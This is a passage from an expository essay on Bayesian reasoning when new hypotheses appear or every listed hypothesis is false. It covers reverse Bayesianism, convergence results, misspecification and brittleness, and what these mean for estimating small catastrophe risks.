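In the second row, the old evidence has raised the probability of the couriers hypothesis from 10% to 53%, the kind of support that Glymour's puzzle seemed to rule out. In the third row, it is unclear whether the evidence had any effect, because the regulator could have picked 10% for any reason. Wenmackers and Romeijn dislike this freedom. They recommend a hybrid approach, which is to stay silent about unlisted hypotheses while the list is fixed and, when a new one is added, to go back, assign it a prior and update on the old evidence with Bayes' theorem.

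The silent choice always implies a prior, as Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) point out in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*. A posterior of 10% for the couriers corresponds to a prior of about 1.1%. The regulator can therefore consider whether 1.1% is a sensible prior for leaking packages, even if she never meant to choose one.

### Should the old ratios stay the same?

Filters, waste and staff keep the proportions 5 : 6 : 4 in every row of the table. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed this as a general rule in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. If $P$ gives the probabilities before someone becomes aware of a new possibility and $P^+$ gives them afterwards, then for any two possibilities $A$ and $B$ that she had already considered,

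$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Ordinary conditioning also preserves the ratios among the possibilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Reverse Bayesianism preserves them when possibilities are added, so if the regulator later ruled out the couriers, she would return to exactly the probabilities she had before she heard of them.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, explain the appeal with an example about a cinema. You know that tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and you think German is twice as likely as French. Then you remember that the cinema also shows dramas. At first sight, this seems to give you no reason to change how likely you think each language is.

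But suppose you also know that the dramas at this cinema are always French, and you think there is a 40% chance that the film is a drama. The other 60% still splits two to one in favour of German, giving 40% for German and 20% for French. Adding the dramas brings French up to 60%. The ratio between the languages should change here because the new possibility is relevant to which language the film is in.

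An advocate of the rule can answer that it applies only to the most specific possibilities on the original list, such as "French thriller" and "German comedy". Their ratios haven't changed. Steele and Stefánsson deny that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement of rationality, but they propose a restriction with a similar effect. Under it, the ratio of $A$ to $B$ must stay the same only if the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison, either because it excludes both or because supposing it true doesn't change their ratio.

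In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) tests the restriction with two stories that have the same logical structure. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each man a probability of one half of being the singer. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "the singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" both have a probability of one half. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

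Without the restriction, the ratio rule wrongly gives the other tenant zero probability, because "a tenant" and "Bob" were equally probable and must remain so. With the restriction, only the landlord and Bob have to keep their ratio, because the other tenant's singing would exclude both of them. If the other tenant gets 20%, the landlord and Bob get 40% each. The probability that a tenant is singing then rises from 50% to 60%, which seems right because there may now be two tenants.

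In the other story, you give heads and tails on a fair coin a probability of one half each, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on that side instead. Heads and lion are now in the same position as the landlord and Bob, since Stonehenge excludes both. The restricted rule therefore keeps their probabilities equal, and if Stonehenge gets 20%, both fall to 40%. But a fair coin doesn't become less likely to land heads because there are two designs for tails. Heads should stay at 50%, and the whole 20% should come from the lion's probability.

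Restricting the rule to the most specific possibilities doesn't help, because "heads" and "lion" were the most specific ones you had. The coin is therefore a counterexample to the rule that Wenmackers and Romeijn use, while the cinema and the flat are not. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction will handle both stories, because they differ in the attitudes you already had towards possibilities you hadn't thought of. You would have given tails a probability of one half whatever was engraved on it, but you had no such commitment about tenants.

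Risk analysts can easily be in either position. Suppose an engineer assigns a 50% probability to equipment failure and 50% to human error, and the only human error she knows of is a valve left open. Then she discovers another possible human error. If her 50% for human error came from accident records, it should stay at 50% and be divided between the two errors, as with the coin. If she had simply judged an open valve to be about as likely as a broken pump, the total for human error should rise, as with the tenants. Her original probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula can give the right answer in both unless it also takes into account how she arrived at them.

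In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies to these cases by separating two stages. A person must first work out her new set of possibilities (awareness revision), and only then extend her probabilities to it (belief extension). Roussos takes Mahtani's stories to show that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can properly state a rule like reverse Bayesianism. Romanovskiy accepts that the rule has exceptions but would keep it as one part of a wider procedure. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew asks whether the arguments for conditioning also yield a rule for new possibilities. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, counts Pettigrew among those who reject reverse Bayesianism.

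For the laboratory, the ratio rule is reasonable if the regulator judged the three routes separately and the couriers have no connection with any of them. It would be wrong if, for example, the 20% for staff came from a statistic that covered all human error, including errors by couriers.

### Convergence on the truth

If a Bayesian's fixed list of hypotheses includes the true one with a prior above zero, then with probability 1 her predictions will approach the correct ones as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide examined whether this guarantee still holds when hypotheses can be added. It holds if the number of additions is limited, because after the last one she again has a fixed list. If additions can continue forever, the guarantee fails for both the silent and the hybrid versions.

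The silent version can fail even when the true hypothesis is already on the list. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Every so often somebody proposes a new hypothesis under which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the analyst gives it a posterior of 15%. Each time, her probability for tails is at least 15%, when it should be 10%. Because these proposals never stop, her predictions never settle on the true probabilities.

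Sterkenburg and de Heide construct a case in which the hybrid version doesn't prevent this, even though each new hypothesis has to take its prior from a limited reserve. The coin is now fair, and the hypothesis that it is fair is on the list. Each new hypothesis takes half of the remaining reserve, but its inventor has tailored it to the record, so that it gives every past outcome a probability of 1. Its likelihood is therefore 1, while the likelihood of the fair-coin hypothesis halves with every toss. Suppose that a new hypothesis has a prior of only 1 in 2,048, and that the other hypotheses all gave each of the last 20 outcomes a probability of 1/2. The posterior odds in favor of the new hypothesis, against all the others combined, are then at least about 500 to 1. If it implies a 90% chance of heads on the next toss, the analyst will expect heads with a probability of about 90%. Further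 tosses will discredit it, but by then someone can have tailored another hypothesis to the longer record.

Earman feared that theories proposed late would start with too little probability to compete. The worry here is the opposite, because a tiny prior does not stop a theory built to fit the data from competing.

The proof requires an endless supply of false hypotheses and an analyst who accepts them all. Sterkenburg and de Heide agree that real scientists would be more selective and would look for new hypotheses mostly when the old ones fitted badly. So the result doesn't show that a regulator who adds a fourth threat model will be misled. But tailoring hypotheses to the evidence is still a danger in risk analysis, because after an accident it is easy to devise an explanation that makes every detail look inevitable.

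Their repair is to give a newcomer no credit for the past. They stipulate that its likelihood on the data so far equals the probability that the analyst herself gave to those data as they came in:

$$P(E_1, \dots, E_t \mid H_{\text{new}}) = \prod_{s=1}^{t} P(E_s \mid E_1, \dots, E_{s-1})$$

Here $E_s$ is the observation at step $s$, and each factor is her forecast at the time, based on the list she then had. For the first addition to a list, this means setting $L$ equal to $S$, so the new hypothesis's posterior when it is added equals its prior. After that, its probability rises or falls with the success of its own predictions. With this stipulation and a limited reserve, Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that forecasts of the next observation converge once the true hypothesis is on the list. They conjecture that forecasts of the more distant future also converge, but have not proved this.

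The drawback of this repair is that it ignores the evidence that prompted the new hypothesis. If the restaurant inspector gives contaminated strips a prior of 1 in 100, their posterior is also 1 in 100, even though five positive results made her think of them. She remains 99% sure that the kitchen is careless. To change that, she has to test more dishes with the same strips, and another five positives would raise the probability of contamination to 97%. More tests are easy to run in a restaurant, but an analyst who has just thought of a new way for a reactor to fail can't collect more accidents on demand. It would be unreasonable to make her ignore a near miss because it happened a week before she understood it.

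The opposing argument is that data which suggested a hypothesis may also have influenced its prior, so using them in Bayes' theorem would count them twice. This is less of a problem if the analyst can set the prior from other evidence. The inspector could ask the manufacturer how often batches of strips go bad. That figure doesn't depend on her five dishes, so she can still use the dishes as evidence. No such figure exists for a hypothesis that someone assembled from the details of one accident, so it is safer to judge that hypothesis on new data.

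### De Canson's defence of the catch-all

De Canson rejects the view, which much of this work starts from, that standard Bayesianism can't handle new possibilities and needs an amendment. On the orthodox view, a rational person's probabilities cover a fixed space of everything that is possible, and if she has a probability for a proposition, she also has one for its negation. Suppose someone gives you a wrapped book and you wonder whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. If you have a probability for "a novel or poems", you also have one for "neither", which is a catch-all. The ordinary rules of probability require this catch-all, whether or not you expect to think of anything new.

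Now you hear of short stories for the first time. On the usual account, your space of possibilities has expanded. De Canson holds that you have instead split "neither" into "short stories" and "something else still", just as you might split "poems" into verse and prose poems on learning of that distinction. On this view, whenever a person's awareness grows, she comes to distinguish possibilities that she used to lump together.

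The main objection to this is that nobody can rationally assign a probability to a hypothesis without content. De Canson answers that we can know a lot about a catch-all without being able to say what is in it. If the friend who gave you the book loves experimental literature, you have reason to think it is neither a novel nor poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to expect that the right one has not been proposed yet.

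Hypotheses other than catch-alls can also be hard to assign probabilities to. A layman who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry, quantum gravity or something else understands none of the three, and scientists often can't say how strongly the evidence favours one well-understood theory over another. If difficulty were a reason not to assign probabilities, Bayesians would have to stop assigning them to many of the hypotheses they care about.

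This leaves the person who is convinced that all books are novels or poems, and so has no "neither" to split. De Canson accepts that orthodox Bayesianism counts her as irrational, but traces this to a much older problem: the theory demands that people recognise every necessary truth and every logical relation, which nobody does. This is a fair philosophical reply, but it helps less in practice, because an engineer who is wrongly sure that her list of hypotheses is complete is in the same position.

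The argument removes one reason for banning catch-alls on principle. But the examples work because the person has some relevant knowledge, such as a friend's tastes or the record of past theories. A regulator might similarly use the record of earlier safety assessments to judge how likely it is that her own assessment has missed something. She would still struggle to estimate how probable a particular pattern of virus traces would be if it had. The account also describes what happens when a catch-all splits but doesn't specify how much of its probability each part should get.

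### How large should the new prior be?

None of these proposals determines how much probability a new hypothesis should get. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave that to considerations outside their framework, such as base rates. Reverse Bayesianism determines only how to divide the remaining probability among the old hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide require only that the priors of new hypotheses come from a finite reserve of probability.

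For the laboratory, the choice matters more than anything else in the calculation. If the regulator lets the old evidence count and keeps the old ratios, the results are:

| Prior for couriers among the four | Posterior for couriers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% (an equal share) | 77% |

The size of an equal share, which Wenmackers and Romeijn use in their restaurant example, depends on how finely the analyst divides her list, so it is less neutral than it looks. If the regulator had treated waste and staff as a single hypothesis about careless handling, the list would have three entries instead of four, and the couriers' equal share would be a third instead of a quarter.

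A catch-all with a definite probability would at least limit how much she could give a new hypothesis. If she had reserved 10% for everything she might have missed, she couldn't now give the couriers more than 10% without admitting that the reserve was too small. But it may have been too small, and the fact that she overlooked an obvious route is some evidence of that.

The best source for the prior is information unrelated to the virus traces, such as the courier company's records of damaged packages. Analysts can often find such information for a familiar fault that they forgot to list. But there are usually no records for a route to catastrophe that nobody had thought of before, so two careful analysts could choose priors that differ by a factor of a hundred without either breaking any of these rules.

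## What does Bayesian updating do when no listed hypothesis is true?

An analyst can apply Bayes' theorem only to the hypotheses she has listed. The calculation runs as usual even when all of them are false, which is called misspecification. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that misspecification is usual, since a likelihood almost never describes exactly how the data arose.

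### The posterior settles on the nearest hypothesis

As data accumulate, the posterior normally concentrates on the listed hypothesis that is closest to the truth, where "closest" has a particular meaning. Let $g(x)$ be the true probability of an observation $x$, and $p(x)$ its probability under a hypothesis. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the hypothesis is

$$D(g \,\|\, p) = \sum_x g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{p(x)}$$

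The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. It weights each observation by its true probability $g(x)$, so errors about common observations tend to count for more than errors about rare ones.

This measure comes straight out of Bayes' theorem. Each observation $x$ multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by $p_i(x)/p_j(x)$, which adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. Over many observations, the average addition approaches its expected value, and that is the difference between the two divergences:

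$$\frac{1}{n}\,\log\frac{P(H_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(H_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} \;\to\; D(g \,\|\, p_j) - D(g \,\|\, p_i)$$

The prior odds add a fixed amount, which becomes negligible when divided by a large $n$. If $H_i$ is nearer to the truth, the right-hand side is positive and the odds in its favour grow exponentially.

For a finite list, this argument assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, finite divergences, and a single nearest hypothesis with a prior above zero. Lists with continuous parameters or infinitely many models need further technical conditions. Jewson credits the general result to Berk's 1966 work and to later papers, including one by Kleijn and van der Vaart.

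Suppose that a coin is fair, but the analyst lists only "30% heads" and "60% heads". The divergence is 0.087 for the first hypothesis and 0.020 for the second, using natural logarithms. If she starts with equal priors and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of "60% heads" are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{50} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{50} \approx 790$$

to 1. If exactly half of all further tosses are heads too, she gets the following results:

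| Tosses | Heads | Odds for "60% heads" over "30% heads" | Chance of so few heads if "60% heads" were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 790 to 1 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 100 | 630,000 to 1 | 0.26% |
| 1,000 | 500 | about $10^{29}$ to 1 | about 1 in 10 billion |

She becomes surer of a false hypothesis even as the evidence against it mounts, because the odds only compare it with the other hypothesis, which fits the data even worse. Her forecasts also get worse. Before the first toss, she averaged the two hypotheses and gave heads a probability of 45%. After 100 tosses she gives it 60%, which is twice as far from the truth. More tosses won't help. Jewson notes that, in general, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of misspecification doesn't.

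If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, chance determines which one a Bayesian comes to believe. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) considers a fair coin when the listed hypotheses are "20% heads" and "80% heads". Each head multiplies the odds for "80% heads" by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 10, which makes the odds at least a million to 1 in favour of one of the hypotheses.

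The posterior can still mean something in such cases. Jewson describes a proof by Bissiri and co-authors that the posterior is the distribution $q$ over the parameters $\theta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\log p(y;\theta)\right] + D(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $y$ is the data and $\pi$ the prior. The first term measures how badly the parameters fit the data, and the second how far $q$ has moved from the prior. Nothing in this requires a true hypothesis. On this reading, odds of 790 to 1 mean that "60% heads" is much the better of the two at predicting the tosses, but not that it is probably true.

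### Why a good everyday fit says little about catastrophes

The hypothesis closest to the truth overall may not be the closest on the question the analyst cares about. Suppose an instrument at a plant reads high or low each year with equal probability, and the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year. The analyst lists two hypotheses, each with one mistake. "Safe" has the correct probabilities for the instrument but puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million a year. "Risky" has the correct chance of a catastrophe but puts the probability of a high reading at 60% each year.

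The divergence is 0.006 for "safe" and 0.020 for "risky", so the posterior moves towards "safe", which understates the risk a thousandfold. After 1,000 years with 500 high readings and one catastrophe, the odds for "safe" are about 2 million to 1. The catastrophe multiplied the odds for "risky" by 1,000, but the instrument readings multiplied the odds for "safe" by over 700 million. She could have avoided this by listing every combination of the two assumptions, if she had known to vary those two.

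Continuous measurements raise the same problem. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) consider an analyst who fits bell curves (Gaussian distributions) to data that don't follow one. With enough data, her posterior settles on the bell curve with the correct mean and standard deviation, whatever quantity she wants to estimate. This curve gives a probability of about 2 in a billion to values at least six standard deviations from the mean. Under other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, that probability can be as high as 1 in 36, about 14 million times higher. Owhadi and colleagues concede that nobody would mistake data from such an extreme distribution for a bell curve. They worry more about a distribution that looks like a bell curve in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails.

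Suppose each measurement comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, except that 1 in 10,000 comes from a curve five times as wide. A deviation of more than 6 is then nearly 12,000 times as probable as under the narrow curve alone. But a sample of 1,000 measurements has a 90% chance of containing none from the wide curve, and no analysis of such a sample could reveal that the wide curve exists.

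Brehmer and Strokorb proved a general result of this kind in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019). They studied proper scoring rules, which grade probability forecasts so that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. The logarithmic score, on which the Kullback–Leibler divergence is based, is one such rule. If a small amount of a heavier-tailed distribution is mixed into any forecast, the difference in expected score goes to zero as the amount shrinks, but the mixture's far tail stays heavier than the original's for any nonzero amount. This holds for every proper scoring rule, up to some technical conditions, so a forecast can have an almost perfect average score and still have a badly wrong tail.

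### A regression that fails on easy data

The convergence result can also take a very long time to apply. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this by simulation for linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. They predicted an outcome from a weighted sum of up to 50 variables, averaging over 51 models with standard priors. The models used from 0 to 50 of the variables, and every model assumed that random noise in the outcome has the same spread everywhere.

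In the simulated data, the outcome depended on four variables. About half of the data points, chosen by coin toss, had all variables and the outcome set to exactly zero, with no noise. The rest had random values and ordinary noise. One of the listed models could represent the true relationship, with the right four variables and weights, and was wrong only about the noise. That model also contained the listed distribution closest to the true one.

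The posterior favoured models with far too many variables, even though the zero points lie exactly on the line that the analyst hopes to find. With up to about 100 observations, the squared prediction error was roughly three times that of the best listed model, and the method also underestimated its errors. When Grünwald and van Ommen generated data with constant noise, the same method did very well.

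With 50 variables, the posterior recovered only at very large sample sizes. With 100, recovery took much longer, and the researchers suspect that with infinitely many it would never come, though they haven't proved this. Lengthening the list of models slowed recovery because none of the added models corrected the assumption about the noise.

This happens partly because a blend of wrong hypotheses can be closer to the truth than any of them. In the coin example, putting two thirds of the weight on "60% heads" and one third on "30% heads" gives heads a probability of exactly 50%. The posterior soon moves away from this blend when there are only two hypotheses, but it can stay spread over a blend of dozens of flexible regression models for a long time. The blend does well on the logarithmic score, which Bayes' theorem uses to update the weights, while most of the models in it predict poorly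 by squared error.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to find out whether real data cause similar failures. The simulation still shows that, even in a textbook model, an analyst can't rely on updating to favor the hypothesis nearest the truth within any reasonable amount of data.

### The dispute over brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues proved that the posterior can be substantially wrong even when the list contains a hypothesis very close to the truth. They measured closeness by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

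Bayesian inference is robust in some simple cases. Suppose a bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and gets 10 heads in 10 tosses, so the probability that it is the coin that always lands heads is 91%. If the analyst miscounts the coins slightly, or the fair coins are a little unbalanced, the answer hardly changes. This robustness can fail when the outcomes are decimal numbers.

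Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution over values between 0 and 1, and observes a single value, 0.5. Her model has a parameter $\theta$, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that shifts the distribution from low values to high ones, and her posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. Now suppose her model instead had a probability density a billion times lower within a tiny interval around 0.5 for every $\theta$ below 0.999. The interval can be so narrow that no distribution changes noticeably. But the observed value would be a billion times less likely than before for every $\theta$ below 0.999, so her estimate would jump to nearly 1. A similar change to the model would send it to nearly 0.

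The theorem generalises this example. For almost any model with continuous outcomes, and however small the alterations must be, they can move the posterior estimate to any value in the range the model allows if the data are precise enough, regardless of how much data there is. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, proved a similar result for an analyst who specifies prior beliefs about any finite number of summaries of the distribution, such as its mean and variance, but leaves the rest open.

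Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but deny that it matters much in practice. In their example, the data are 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, and an ordinary analysis gives a posterior mean of 0.26 for a parameter whose true value is 0.30. To push the estimate above 0.99, one has to cut notches in the model at exactly those four points. The parameter values that survive explain the data terribly, since at 0.99 the chance of four values no higher than 0.40 is about $10^{-38}$. Nobody would know where to cut the notches before seeing the data, or believe in them afterwards.

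The statistician Michael Evans, who reviewed a companion paper, adds that real measurements have limited precision, so the set of possible data is finite. He also suspects that the class of priors is too large to be informative. Owhadi and colleagues maintain that the results carry over to fine discretisations, but these may have to be very fine. If the analyst specifies only her beliefs about the mean, their bound guarantees that alternative priors can move the estimate of the mean from 0.5 to 0.9 once she measures to about one part in a million. If she also specifies two further summaries, the guarantee requires a precision of a few parts in $10^{15}$, though the estimate may be sensitive to the prior at coarser precision too.

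Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out this way of testing robustness altogether. They also give an example without extreme notches. An analyst wants the probability that a quantity exceeds 0.75, and assumes only that its mean is, on average, 0.375. Before she sees the data, the highest estimate compatible with this assumption is 0.5. If the probability of the data can differ by a factor of up to 4 between distributions on her list, the highest estimate rises to 0.8 after she sees the data. With a factor of up to 100, it rises to 0.99. If the data are equally probable under every distribution, the estimate is stable, but she learns nothing from the data. Wasserman considered the challenge still unanswered at the end of 2013 (*Wasserman on Wasserman*).

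The critics seem right about notches, which are no reason to distrust an ordinary estimate of a mean. But when estimating the risk of a catastrophe, a small change can matter even if it isn't tailored to the data. Moving a probability of 1 in 10,000 from uneventful outcomes to a catastrophe produces a distribution that differs from the original by only 1 in 10,000 in total variation distance. That difference is negligible in a forecast of a coin toss, but it multiplies a risk of 1 in a million by about 100.

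### Predictive checks

Most statistical remedies for misspecification work on the data the analyst already has, which may not include the relevant event. Suppose an unlisted fault gives a plant a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year. The analyst lists only yearly risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, gives them equal priors, and has thirty uneventful years of records. Even with the fault, there was a 74% chance of thirty uneventful years. Her posterior for the higher listed risk is 49%, and her overall estimate is about 1 in 2,000 a year.

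A predictive check compares the data with what the listed hypotheses predicted. Evans recommends checking the model first, and checking the prior only if the model passes. The model is suspect if the data are surprising under every distribution in it. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) treats an unappealing posterior as a reason to question the model and add information, rather than a result that must be accepted.

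The last column of the coin table is such a check. After 100 tosses it gives mild evidence that "60% heads" is false, and after 1,000 it leaves no doubt. The food inspector began to suspect her test strips in the same way. The check gives the analyst a reason to look for a missing hypothesis, but doesn't identify it.

For the plant, the check reveals no problem, because thirty uneventful years had a probability of at least 97% under both listed hypotheses. Checks on other data may still help, for instance if the plant has had more small leaks than either hypothesis predicts. But passing a check shows only that a model fits the kinds of event in the record.

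### Discounted and robust posteriors

Another remedy is to give the data less influence by raising the likelihood to a power $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_w(\theta \mid y) \propto \pi(\theta)\,p(y;\theta)^w$$

With $w = 1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with $w = 0$ the analyst's probabilities never change. For the coin, $w = 1/2$ cuts the odds for "60% heads" after 100 tosses from 790 to 28. It doesn't change which hypothesis the data favor, and after 1,000 tosses the odds are still above $10^{14}$.

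Discounting helped much more with the regression. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries various powers and chooses the one at which individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior, rather than their blend, best predict each next observation. It predicted far better than standard Bayes on the troublesome data and almost as well when the model was correct. Other methods in Jewson's review choose the power $w$ so that an interval labelled 95% would contain the nearest parameter value in about 95% of repeated samples. Misspecification normally breaks this property, and a single power can't generally restore it for all parameters at once.

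Jewson also covers methods that replace the likelihood with a different measure of fit. The logarithmic score penalises a hypothesis without limit as its probability for some observation approaches zero, so one outlier can dominate the result. Many alternatives cap or reduce that influence. This makes sense if the outlier is a recording error, but it could be dangerous in risk analysis, where the outlier may be a near miss and the most informative observation. An older approach replaces the bell curve with a distribution with heavier tails. This raises the estimated probability of extreme events, but without extreme data, the size of the increase depends largely on the analyst's choice of tail. Jewson calls the field new and fast-moving, and warns that even very complex models may be misspecified.

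Discounting the data does not correct the plant estimate. Thirty uneventful years barely changed the odds, so halving their influence only raises the posterior probability of the higher listed risk from 49.3% to 49.6%. Discounting moves the analyst back towards her prior, which gave zero probability to a risk of 1 in 100.

### Weights from predictive performance

An analyst can also combine models according to how well they predict, rather than asking which one is true. In stacking, which Yao and colleagues studied for problems where the true model isn't on the list, the analyst chooses the weights whose combined forecast does best on data left out of the fitting. For the coin, where neither hypothesis is true, stacking gives weights of two thirds and one third, and the combined forecast is the correct 50% chance of heads. The weights aren't probabilities that the hypotheses are true.

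Predictive performance is not always a reliable guide, though. Grünwald and van Ommen used cross-validation, which also scores models on left-out data. It had severe problems with their data when they used it to select a single regression model. When they used it to choose the power $w$, it worked with squared error but failed badly with the logarithmic score.

For the plant, stacking with the logarithmic score is worse than ordinary updating. Every left-out year is uneventful, so the forecast that gives an uneventful year the highest probability scores best. Stacking therefore puts all the weight on the lower listed risk, and the estimate falls from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in a million, when the true risk is 1 in 100. This happens even though thirty years of data barely distinguish the two hypotheses, because stacking picks the best-scoring weights however small their advantage.

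Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem implies that a different scoring rule wouldn't solve this. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens their result and argues that using proper scores for tails has no benefit if they can show only whether a forecast's tail is exactly right. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating forecasts of rare events can take large samples even where suitable scores exist.

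### The posterior as one input to a judgement

Williamson and Goldstein (2015) observe in *Posterior Belief Assessment* that in a complex problem the analyst doesn't fully believe her own prior or likelihood. Their example is a statistical model that estimates sea temperatures by combining ocean measurements with a computer simulation. For convenience, the model treats the simulator's error as a separate term added to its output. An oceanographer could object that the resulting ocean wouldn't obey the equations of fluid motion. Because the posterior follows from such assumptions, nobody has to accept it as their own opinion.

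The usual response is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst repeats the calculation under other assumptions. Williamson and Goldstein point out that she has no formal way to ensure that she has tried all the reasonable ones, and no rule for what to conclude if the answers differ. They treat each posterior as information about what she would believe after full reflection, rather than averaging over the alternatives by probability, because she already knows that none of them is true. She states directly what she expects a few key quantities to be and how closely she thinks the various analyses track her considered judgement. Their method uses these statements to compute a revised estimate, which they prove is closer to her underlying beliefs than the original posterior.

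An estimate closer to her beliefs isn't necessarily closer to the truth, and if she has never thought of the fault at the plant, her beliefs don't include it either. But this approach lets her use knowledge that is in neither the model nor the thirty years of records. For example, she may know that similar plants have had accidents of kinds nobody had listed, and conclude that 1 in 2,000 is too low. How far she should raise the estimate depends on her judgement of how often such lists have missed something important.

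## How far can an omitted possibility move the estimate of a small risk?

Suppose that, under the listed hypotheses, a plant has a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe each year. An engineer suspects that the list omits a design fault that would raise that chance to 1 in 100, and she gives the fault a prior probability of 1%. The plant then runs for 50 years without an accident.

Fifty quiet years are almost certain if the listed hypotheses are right. If the fault exists, they have a probability of $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The posterior for the fault is therefore

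$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.605}{0.01 \times 0.605 + 0.99 \times 0.99995} \approx 0.6\%$$

and the total yearly risk is

$$0.0061 \times \frac{1}{100} + 0.9939 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{6}{100{,}000}$$

That is about 60 times the listed figure, and nearly all of it comes from a hypothesis she thinks is 99.4% likely to be false. The plant would have to run for about 460 years without incident before the fault added as little to the risk as the listed hypotheses do. Even a prior of 1 in 6,000 would double the listed figure after 50 years.

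How much the omission matters also depends on how often the fault would cause a catastrophe. With the prior kept at 1%, the results after 50 quiet years are:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe if the fault exists | Posterior for the fault | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.005% | 6 in a million |
| 1 in 50 | 0.37% | 74 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.61% | 62 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.95% | 11 in a million |
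| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 2 in a million |

Omitting a possible fault distorts the estimate most when the fault would cause a catastrophe about once in a period as long as the record. A fault that caused catastrophes much more often would probably have caused one already, and one that caused them much less often would add little to the risk. After $n$ years without a catastrophe, a fault with yearly chance $r$ of causing one adds roughly its prior probability times $r(1-r)^n$ to the estimate for the next year. For a given prior, this is largest at $r = 1/(n+1)$.

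### When the argument itself may be flawed

The engineer had a particular fault in mind, but often an analyst only suspects that an assessment has gone wrong somewhere. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, handle this by splitting the probability of a catastrophe $X$ according to whether the argument behind the estimate is sound ($A$) or not ($\neg A$):

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

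A safety report can supply only $P(X \mid A)$, because its writers can't allow for mistakes they haven't noticed. Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, bringing the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

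Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds. The theory $T$ may be inadequate, the model $M$ built from it may be inadequate, or the calculation $C$ may contain a mistake. Assuming that mistakes in calculation don't depend on the other two, they write

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory would be Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model would specify which bodies to include and their positions, speeds and masses. The calculation would use the theory and the model to find the probability of impact.

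An inadequate theory is usually an omitted hypothesis, because the analyst would have used a better theory if she had known of one. A model flaw is an omission if she left out something that matters, such as the pull of another planet, but not if she entered the wrong mass for an asteroid. A calculation error is not an omission. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones, and no extra hypothesis about spaceflight would have prevented that.

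For a model failure, Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on 1 March 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one fisherman. By this account, the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. (The paper describes this as lithium-7 decaying. Lithium-7 is a stable nucleus, though, and it breaks up in a bomb because fast neutrons hit it.)

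Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is Ord and colleagues' example of a theory failure. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat. The actual age is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times as long. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactive heating, which nobody knew about when Kelvin made the estimate.

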